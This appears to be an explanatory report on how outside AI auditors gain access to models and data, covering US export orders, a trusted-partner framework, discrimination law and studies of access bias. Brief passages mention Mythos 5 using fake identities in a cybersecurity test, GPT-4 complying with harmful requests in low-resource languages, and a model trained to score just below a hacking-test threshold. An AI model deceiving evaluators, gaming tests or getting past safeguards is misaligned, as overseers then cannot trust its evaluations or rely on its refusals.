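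Neither Anthropic's statements nor the news coverage shows whether any outside evaluators kept their access to Fable 5 between 12 and 30 June. The UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations had tested the model's safeguards before the launch. As written, the order covered the institute's British staff and any foreigner working for an American evaluator, and Anthropic then suspended access for all users. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that expert safety researchers were continuing to test Fable 5, but did not say whether they were outsiders. The US government's testers examined the original safeguards and a new filter that Anthropic built to block the Amazon technique.

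Under any similar order in future, an evaluator with an international team would have to check the nationality of its staff or keep some of them off the work. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. Ordinary identity checks might not be enough, since a US driving licence usually doesn't show citizenship.

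### The government's trusted partners

The other US measure began ten days earlier, with the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). This executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers could give the government access up to 30 days before "other trusted partners", whom the government and developers would choose together. The stated aims were to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. The director of the National Security Agency would use a classified test to decide which models were covered.

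The White House had already tried to influence such choices. Earlier in 2026, it opposed Anthropic's plan to give 70 more organisations access to its Mythos Preview model, which about 50 already had, according to the newsletter item *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* (2026). It objected on national security grounds and because it doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve everyone.

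By late June the government was approving users directly. More than 100 American companies and institutions, many of them in the Fortune 500, were expected to regain access to Mythos 5 after the June order was partly eased. Nordqvist (2026) noted in *US clears limited return of Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model* that the administration had not publicly explained how it was selecting them. On the same day, OpenAI confirmed that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. OpenAI was under pressure from the administration to do this and did not want the arrangement to become the long-term default, according to *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) by the risk consultancy RANE.

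In July CNBC reported that the government was taking over the choice of partners. According to the summary in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI now needed approval for the partner lists of their cybersecurity schemes. Quartz (2026) added that a new programme called Gold Eagle would make these decisions centrally. The White House still called participation voluntary, which CNBC's sources disputed. Under its own terms, the executive order cannot be read as authorising compulsory licensing, but a company that had just lost its newest models for almost three weeks might not feel free to refuse.

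The White House completed the framework in August and showed it only to participating companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear who would count as a trusted partner, or whether any foreign government could. Another Axios report, *Scoop* (2026), said the framework called for high-security storage of the models and detailed logs of who used them. The text was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

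Keeping the hacking test secret may be justified, because a developer could otherwise train a model to score just below the threshold. That argument doesn't apply to the conditions for becoming a partner, such as security standards or a role in defending infrastructure. Publishing those conditions would let applicants know what to improve.

The order doesn't mention independent evaluators, and its aims suggest a list of mainly defenders. Still, the framework did not keep out every private evaluator. METR began its assessment at Anthropic on 12 August, and Apollo Research tested a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra in September. No public source shows whether the government approved either evaluator, or whether evaluators need its approval.

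Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported in September that Anthropic had left the UK AI Security Institute out of pre-release testing for the first time. Anthropic gave no explanation, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026). There is no evidence that it excluded the institute for recently catching Mythos 5 using fake identities in a cybersecurity test. A more likely cause is the White House's request, since withdrawn, that US officials test new models first.

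### Reasons, appeals and accreditation

Financial auditors and people who need a security clearance also have to pass checks before they see confidential material, but they have clearer rights than most AI auditors if they are refused access.

| What the applicant wants | Who decides | Reasons for a refusal | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-public platform data in the EU | National coordinator | Yes | National courts |
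| A place in a developer's programme | The developer | Often none | None outside the company |
| Access despite the June order | US Commerce Department | Anthropic got no details | Very limited |
| Trusted-partner status | US government, with the developer | No published duty to give any | No published procedure |
| Registration to audit US listed companies | Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | Written notice | Financial regulator, then a federal court |
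| US security clearance | A government agency | In writing, as far as security allows | A panel of at least three people |

The two American measures offer little protection. Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the usual rules for challenging federal agencies in court. The June executive order states that it creates no right enforceable against the government, so an evaluator that failed to become a trusted partner would need another legal ground to sue.

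Accountants who audit companies listed in the US need a state licence, which requires an exam and work experience. Their firm must also register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after Enron and other accounting scandals. The board normally has 45 days to approve an application, ask for more information or refuse in writing. It then inspects registered firms, and does so every year if they audit more than 100 listed companies. Foreign firms can also register.

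Registration shows that a firm has met a common standard, so it doesn't have to prove its basic fitness to each new client. AI auditors have no equivalent, so they have to satisfy each developer or authority separately. Raji has proposed a board to certify them, and in September 2025 the British government announced that it would convene a group to lay the foundations for an AI auditing profession, beginning with a voluntary code of ethics. An official register could stop companies from deciding who is competent to audit them. But fees and paperwork would probably favour large consultancies over journalists and small nonprofits, so registration makes more sense as a condition for seeing confidential material than for testing public products.

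A security clearance establishes only whether someone can be trusted with secrets. US investigators look at matters such as debts, criminal conduct and foreign ties, and agencies clear only citizens, with limited exceptions. Even people with clearance may see only the information they need for their work. An AI developer could apply the same principle by letting an evaluator study one model's safeguards without seeing how the company trained the model.

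A 1995 executive order lets people who are denied a security clearance ask for the documents behind the decision, reply in writing and appear in person before an official. Most members of the panel that hears their appeal must come from outside the security field. The government already manages these steps for its own secrets, so it could offer similar ones to organisations that apply to be trusted partners. Such steps would not guarantee a fair result. In clearance cases, an agency head can withhold any of them for national security reasons, and since a 1988 Supreme Court ruling, judges have generally declined to review whether an agency was right to refuse a clearance.

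## How admission rules can discriminate

US agencies openly refuse security clearances to most foreigners. Other access conditions can keep out many more people from one group than from another, even when they don't mention nationality or ethnic origin. European lawyers call this indirect discrimination if the condition has no adequate justification. The US term is disparate impact.

### How a neutral rule excludes a group

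Suppose a developer lets outsiders study its model only if they belong to a university or research institute. Of the people able to do the work, 1,000 belong to group A and 1,000 to group B. In group A, 60% have an affiliation. In group B only 30% do, perhaps because more of its members work for small charities or live where universities have few posts. If the developer admits everyone who meets the rule, it takes 600 people from group A and 300 from group B. The selection ratio is

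0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5.

The developer never asked which group anyone belonged to. The ratio is below 1 only because affiliations are rarer in group B. A rule unrelated to the groups, such as admitting people born on even-numbered days, would give a ratio of about 1.

Adding a second condition can widen the gap. Suppose applicants also need approval from an ethics board, and 80% of the affiliated people in group A can get it but only 50% of those in group B. The developer then admits 48% of group A and 15% of group B, and the ratio falls to 0.31.

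A low ratio doesn't prove that a rule is unfair. If people without an institution were much more likely to leak a model, the developer might have a good reason to exclude them.

### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule, which pymetrics used to check its models, comes from guidelines on hiring tests that four US agencies adopted in 1978. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The affiliation rule's ratio is 0.5, well below this threshold.

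*The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact* (2004) describes the rule as intuitive but ambiguous, both in its definition and in practice. One problem is that the ratio can mislead when few people apply. If ten people from each group apply and the developer admits six from one group and three from the other, the ratio is 0.5, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 37% of the time. With 100 applicants from each group and the same admission rates, it would do so less than 0.01% of the time.

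The result can also depend on whether one compares admission rates or refusal rates. If 98% of group A and 90% of group B pass a security check, the ratio of their pass rates is 0.92, which satisfies the rule, but members of group B are five times as likely to fail.

The most serious problem for audits is that most people without an affiliation will not apply once the developer announces its affiliation rule. The developer might then receive 600 applications from group A and 300 from group B, accept them all and report a ratio of 1 between the groups' acceptance rates. The guidelines partly allow for this, because a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if an employer's actions have disproportionately discouraged one group from applying.

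### The legal tests

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a legally protected characteristic, such as race or sex. Organisations can rarely justify it, but they have more room to justify a neutral rule that disadvantages a group.

In EU and UK law, the organisation has to show that the rule is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. The rule must work, no less harmful rule may work as well, and the harm must not outweigh the benefit. The EU's Court of Justice applied this test in 2015 to an electricity company in Bulgaria. The company had installed meters at about 1.7 metres in most places, but at six or seven metres in a mostly Roma district, too high for residents to read. The Court accepted that preventing fraud and tampering was a legitimate aim, but told the Bulgarian court to consider whether other measures would achieve this, and whether it was excessive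 to deprive a whole district of readable meters because of what some residents had done. A developer that bans all of a country's citizens because some might steal a model faces a similar objection, at least where the law applies.

The US test comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). A North Carolina power company required a high school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test for jobs where neither was significantly related to performance. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The Supreme Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

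In 1991, Congress added a version of this test to Title VII, the main US law on employment discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department's legal advisers, sets out its three steps. The person complaining must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and "consistent with business necessity". If the employer shows this, the person can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

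The affiliation rule has a legitimate aim, since a university can discipline a researcher who misuses data. But if a contract, insurance and a secure computer would protect the data equally well, the developer would struggle to show that a rule turning away 70% of group B is necessary.

### How the US, EU and UK treat nationality

Nationality and ethnic origin often go together, but the law doesn't always protect both.

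| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main protection | Title VII covers national origin but not citizenship; an immigration law covers citizenship status in hiring | The treaties protect citizens of one member state in another; the race equality directive covers ethnic origin but not nationality | The Equality Act includes nationality in its definition of race |
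| Rule that openly excludes foreigners | Sometimes lawful, but not in hiring if it excludes protected groups without a legal requirement | Generally unlawful against EU citizens, but often not against others | Direct discrimination, unless an exception applies, such as national security |
| Neutral rule that excludes more foreigners | Covered by Title VII if it has a disparate impact by national origin | Needs justification if it disadvantages EU citizens or an ethnic group | Needs justification |

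In 1973 the US Supreme Court ruled that a Texas clothing factory had not broken Title VII by refusing to hire Cecilia Espinoza because she was a Mexican citizen. More than 96% of the workers in the division where she applied had Mexican ancestry, so the company was not excluding people of Mexican origin.

EU law against ethnic discrimination can also fail to cover rules based on country of birth. A Danish lender asked Ismar Huskic for extra proof of identity because his driving licence showed that he was born in Bosnia and Herzegovina. He was a Danish citizen, and the lender did not ask the same of his Danish-born partner. In 2017 the Court of Justice found no discrimination by ethnic origin, because the rule affected everyone born outside the EU and a few neighbouring countries rather than a particular ethnic group. By that reasoning, identity checks that burden researchers from most of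 the world might be easier to defend than checks that burden one ethnic group.

### Employers who misread export controls

Developers may exclude foreigners because they fear breaking US export controls, but those controls normally treat permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum like citizens. A US immigration law also forbids employers with at least four workers from discriminating against most of these people in hiring, unless another law, a regulation or a government contract requires it.

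The Justice Department has pursued several employers for applying export controls too broadly. In 2018 the law firm Clifford Chance agreed to pay $132,000 after excluding non-citizens and dual citizens from a document review project. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the department found that the company had required permanent residents to show a foreign passport before they could start work.

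The department also sued SpaceX in August 2023, alleging that the company had discouraged refugees and people granted asylum from applying and refused to consider them. SpaceX had claimed that under export controls it could hire only citizens and permanent residents. The department dropped the case in February 2025, so no judge decided whether the allegations were true.

The Clifford Chance case is the closest to an audit, because the firm was staffing a team to read a client's confidential documents. An evaluator that kept a refugee off its team to satisfy a developer could make the same mistake. But an order like the one the Commerce Department sent Anthropic in June 2026 might let the evaluator argue in its defence that the law required the exclusion.

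### Whether these laws reach outside auditors

Title VII protects employees and job applicants, so it normally doesn't protect an outside auditor from discrimination by the developer. It does cover the auditor's own employer, so a nonprofit that assigned staff by ethnic origin to please a developer could be liable. Some US courts have also let people sue organizations that would not have employed them. In 1973, a federal appeals court let a male nurse sue a hospital that had stopped him from working for female patients, although the patients would have been his employers. An evaluator whom OpenAI refused to approve for Transluce's team might make a similar argument, but other courts have rejected it.

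Laws on contracts and services may be more useful. A US law from 1866 gives everyone the same right to make contracts regardless of race, which should cover an agreement between a developer and an auditor. California's civil rights law covers all kinds of businesses, and its protected characteristics include citizenship and primary language. But both laws generally require proof of intentional discrimination, so they would not apply to the affiliation rule. California's law also protects only people within the state's jurisdiction, so it would probably not help a researcher in Lagos.

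The UK's Equality Act covers services offered to the public or a section of it, and the EU's race equality directive covers publicly available services and self-employed work. These laws could plausibly apply to an open programme of research access. It is harder to apply them to a private invitation to a single evaluator.

Public authorities have wider duties. When coordinators apply the Digital Services Act, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids them to discriminate on grounds including ethnic origin and language. But the affiliation condition is in the Act itself, so a researcher who objected to it would have to persuade the courts that the legislature had violated the Charter. In the US, the Constitution forbids the government to discriminate intentionally by race, but it does not forbid unintended disparities. Courts also give the federal government much more freedom to treat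 foreigners differently.

Independent researchers abroad therefore have the weakest protection, although admission rules are most likely to exclude them.

### The US retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement the lowest possible priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) planned to close its remaining cases based only on disparate impact by the end of September. It had already taken down *Title VII and AI* (2023), its Biden-era guidance on how employers might assess hiring tools for adverse impact. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules on discrimination by organisations that receive federal money, which include many universities.

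The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of June 2026 went further by calling the EEOC's approach unconstitutional. Its central argument is that employers who fear lawsuits over statistical gaps will make decisions by race to avoid being sued. New Haven, for example, discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that this was itself unlawful discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel concludes that a rule only needs to rationally serve a valid business purpose, and it presumes that background checks are related to the job. Almost any affiliation rule or security check for auditors would meet that standard.

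Hidden quotas are a real danger, as the Supreme Court has acknowledged. But under the opinion, "business necessity" means little more than usefulness, which makes the word "necessity" nearly redundant. The opinion also treats disparate impact mainly as a way to detect hidden intent, which is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*. The opinion's answer is that there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination at Duke Power, which had segregated its jobs by race.

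Other agencies soon followed. The federal government's personnel office removed references to the 1978 guidelines from its rules on 31 July 2026, according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*. In August the Federal Trade Commission, which Raji had wanted to oversee access to AI systems, gave up all disparate-impact cases (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*). In October the EEOC voted to withdraw guidance on screening applicants for criminal records (Colvin 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). Such screening resembles a security check for auditors.

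The four-fifths rule may be rescinded next. The National Law Review reported in July that the EEOC expected to finish rescinding its part of the 1978 guidelines in November, effective January 2027. The proposal later went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows defends the older approach. She argues that AI screening tools can reject qualified people for reasons even the employer can't explain, and that the legal test of whether a screen measures what the job requires still applies. Agencies can't repeal that test. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) notes that employers will remain liable for disparate impact even if the guidelines disappear. Applicants can still sue, but without the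 regulator's help they will have to gather the evidence and fund the case themselves.

### What happens when access depends on discretion

Individual discretion can exclude people, just as written rules can. When one person can decide whether to answer a request, the requester's name may affect the decision. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Causal evidence of racial and institutional biases in accessing paywalled articles* by sending scientists 34,000 emails from fictional PhD students. The experiments measured how scientists use their discretion, not how companies treat AI auditors.

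In the first experiment, the researchers sent 18,000 emails in which a student asked for a copy of a paywalled article. They randomly varied whether the student appeared to be German, Nigerian or Pakistani, which of three US universities the student attended, and whether the article was for a class project or a journal paper, with 1,000 emails for each combination. The German student got replies to 14.8% of delivered emails, the Nigerian student to 11.4% and the Pakistani student to 10.8%. Neither the university nor the purpose made a significant difference.

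The second experiment used 16,000 emails to scientists who had promised in print to share their data on request. The student was either white and English or Black and South African, and attended a higher- or lower-ranked university in either country. Unlike in the first experiment, the university also affected the results.

| Request | Comparison | Reply rates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article | Nigerian and German student | 11.4%, 14.8% | 0.77 |
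| Article | Pakistani and German student | 10.8%, 14.8% | 0.73 |
| Dataset | Black South African and white English student | 12.1%, 14.7% | 0.82 |
| Dataset | University in South Africa and in England | 12.5%, 14.4% | 0.87 |
| Dataset | Lower- and higher-ranked university | 12.4%, 14.5% | 0.86 |

The four-fifths rule would flag the gaps for articles but none of those for datasets, although all five are statistically significant. The dataset effects also add up. The researchers estimated that the South African student had 22.3% lower odds of a reply, a South African university lowered the odds by 20.2%, and a lower rank by 15.7%. They found no robust evidence that these effects depended on one another. If the effects simply multiply, a student with all three disadvantages has

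0.777 × 0.798 × 0.843 ≈ 0.52

times the odds of a student with none.

Scientists who replied sent the article 88.9% of the time, and 94.5% of replies about datasets were positive, with no significant differences between groups. The discrimination was therefore in who got a reply, and a student who got none had no decision to challenge. A few scientists set terms, including one who wanted $1,000 in cryptocurrency for the data.

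The students differed in name, photograph and stated country at once, so the researchers can't fully separate the effect of race from that of nationality. Scientists in a student's own region were considerably more willing to answer the Nigerian and Pakistani students, which suggests that familiarity played a part. The researchers also waited as little as a week for replies about datasets, and couldn't tell ignored emails from those caught by spam filters.

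They also surveyed 376 researchers in 76 countries. Among those who had requested data, 15% in Africa, Asia and Latin America (excluding a few richer countries such as Japan and South Korea) succeeded more than half the time, compared with 34% elsewhere. The survey is weaker evidence than the experiments because few of the 66,000 people invited took part, and those with complaints may have been more likely to respond.

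A company choosing auditors has more at stake than a scientist sharing a dataset, and it usually involves more people in the decision. That could make it more careful or more reliant on prestige. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the requester's university may have mattered more for datasets because sharing data seems riskier, so scientists look for signs that a stranger is trustworthy. If so, companies could favour well-known institutions even more strongly when auditors request access to a model's internals, but nobody has tested this.

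### Language models as gatekeepers

Organisations may hand some of these decisions to AI. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) asked five language models to play a professor deciding who should receive an article, a dataset or the professor's CV. The models approved every request that arrived on its own, whatever country it came from. The researchers then ran about 307,000 prompts that made a model choose between two people who differed only in country, one from a list of 32 mostly rich countries (the "Global North") and one from a list of 80 others (the "Global South").

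| Model | Chose the person from the Global South | Estimated share if both countries had equal income |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | 11–13% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 15% | 11–13% |

The three large models mostly favoured people from poorer countries, so their preference for the Global South shrank or disappeared when incomes were equal. The two small models favoured the Global North regardless of income. They can run on a laptop or phone, which makes them natural choices for a private email assistant.

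Listing the person from the Global South first also multiplied that person's odds of selection by 4.5 on average. Claude declined to choose in about 3% of cases, usually objecting that choosing by nationality alone would be discrimination.

The study shows that testing one request at a time can miss a preference that appears only when places are scarce. It doesn't show how a model would handle a real application with a research plan and references, and developers have since released newer models. Favouring applicants from poorer countries may be a sensible way to break a tie, but using nationality as a stand-in for need could itself be direct discrimination under UK law.

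### Researchers outside Europe and North America

Access to platform data already varies by region. *The World's Growing Information Black Box* (Faust and Arnaudo, 2025) reports that TikTok limited its research interface to qualifying researchers in the US and Europe. Meta's replacement for CrowdTangle requires approval from an ethics board, which universities have but most civil society groups do not. At one Iraqi organisation, ten employees had used CrowdTangle, but Meta approved only one of them for the new tool.

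Faust and Arnaudo also surveyed a network of fact-checkers, activists and researchers, and 75% of the 28 who replied said that studying platforms had become harder. That sample is too small to establish how widespread the problem is, but the Iraqi case shows how the ethics-board rule can work in practice.

A 2026 index by Santini, Leal and colleagues compares the data that 15 platforms provide in Brazil, the UK and the EU. Brazil consistently had the lowest overall scores, and the EU often had the highest. In the UK, researchers could download structured data on all types of adverts from Meta's library. In Brazil, they could do so only for adverts that advertisers had labelled as political or social, and had to browse the rest one by one. An advertiser could therefore avoid scrutiny by leaving off the label.

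The index compares places, not ethnic groups, and legal differences explain some of the gap, since Brazil has no general law on platform transparency. Stronger regulation doesn't always produce more data. Meta stopped running political adverts in the EU rather than meet new transparency rules, and removed its archive of past adverts.

Concerns outside Europe also often centre on disinformation and censorship by governments. Global Partners Digital notes that the Digital Services Act's definition of systemic risk may not fully cover these.

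### What audits miss

Discriminatory admission rules harm the public as well as the researchers they turn away. Facebook became a major channel for hatred of the Rohingya minority in Myanmar, yet Reuters reported in 2018 that the company had only two post reviewers who could speak Burmese in early 2015. Outsiders who knew the language had warned the company, but they couldn't check its moderation records. Language models' safeguards can also fail in some languages. For example, GPT-4 complied with harmful requests in Zulu and Scottish Gaelic that it refused in English.

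Suppose 5% of capable auditors speak a particular language, and a developer picks 20 auditors at random. The chance that at least one of them speaks it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the developer requires auditors to have an affiliation, and speakers of the language are half as likely as others to have one, they make up only about 2.6% of those eligible, and the chance falls to about 40%. If nobody tests the model in that language, the audit will find no problems with how the model handles it, and readers may conclude that there are none.

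Translators can fill part of the gap, as they did in the GPT-4 study. They help less when an auditor doesn't know which slur, rumour or local dispute to look for.

### The case for strict rules

There are three good arguments for strict admission rules. First, any outsider might leak information, and some applicants may be working for a competitor or a foreign government. Second, capacity is limited, since coordinators already take months to process a few dozen applications and a developer can supervise only so many outsiders. Third, institutions provide accountability, which matters most when a court would struggle to enforce a contract against someone on another continent.

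However, requiring an institutional affiliation does not keep out everyone who might misuse data. Aleksandr Kogan, whose app collected the Facebook data that ended up with the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, was a researcher at the University of Cambridge. Nationality rules have a similar weakness, because they exclude many honest foreigners and admit citizens who are willing to sell secrets.

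Precise rules can also be fairer than vague ones. The scientists in the email experiments had no criteria to follow, and the names on the emails influenced them. A developer that replaced its affiliation rule with a general promise to admit "trusted" researchers might admit even fewer people from group B.

### Remedies

Matching each admission condition to the risk would help most. An auditor who works with a model's weights needs a background check, but one who only wants pass rates for groups of several thousand people does not. If the concern is foreign influence, the gatekeeper could examine each applicant's funding and obligations instead of refusing everyone from a country. Individual review takes more work per applicant, so it makes most sense for the few people who need deep access.

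Access to some data needs no vetting. Faust and Arnaudo helped shape a proposal by the Knight-Georgetown Institute to open up the most influential public posts, free of charge. These include posts with at least 10,000 views and those in the top 2% of weekly views within a country or language. The second threshold would bring in posts in small languages that get fewer than 10,000 views.

Gatekeepers could also judge research plans without seeing applicants' names or institutions, and check identities afterwards. This would remove one source of bias from the review of plans, but not from the identity check. If too many people qualified, choosing among them by lottery would be fairer than letting the developer pick those it already knew.

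To help outsiders spot possible discrimination, gatekeepers should publish figures for each stage: how many people started an application, finished it and got access, by country and type of organisation, with the reasons for refusals. Figures on ethnic origin are more sensitive, so a trusted third party could collect them and publish only totals. Small programmes would need to combine several years of data to get a reliable ratio. Gatekeepers would also have to survey people who never applied.

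An appeal only helps applicants who have received a decision, so the developer should also have to reply to applications by a deadline and give reasons. The person hearing the appeal should be able to question the rule itself, because a researcher rejected for having no affiliation will still be rejected if the appeal only checks whether the developer applied its affiliation rule correctly.

Remedies aimed directly at an ethnic group carry legal risks, especially in the US. The EEOC withdrew its affirmative action guidelines in the summer of 2026, and employers can no longer cite good-faith reliance on them as a defence, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). A developer would be safer asking for skills the audit needs, such as fluent Hausa, than reserving places for Nigerians. The language requirement would still favour some groups, but the developer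 could easily justify it.

Sponsored access would let a university or nonprofit vouch for researchers without an institution. The sponsor could provide a secure computer, legal help and a shared ethics board, which might have helped the Iraqi organisation. In the affiliation example, if sponsors supported half of the unaffiliated people in each group, the developer could admit 80% of group A and 65% of group B. The ratio of group B's admission rate to group A's would rise from 0.5 to 0.81, just enough to satisfy the four-fifths rule. But if sponsors relied on personal contacts, and supported half of the unaffiliated people in group A but only a fifth in group B, the ratio would be 0.55. Sponsors therefore need open applications and money set aside for people they don't already know.
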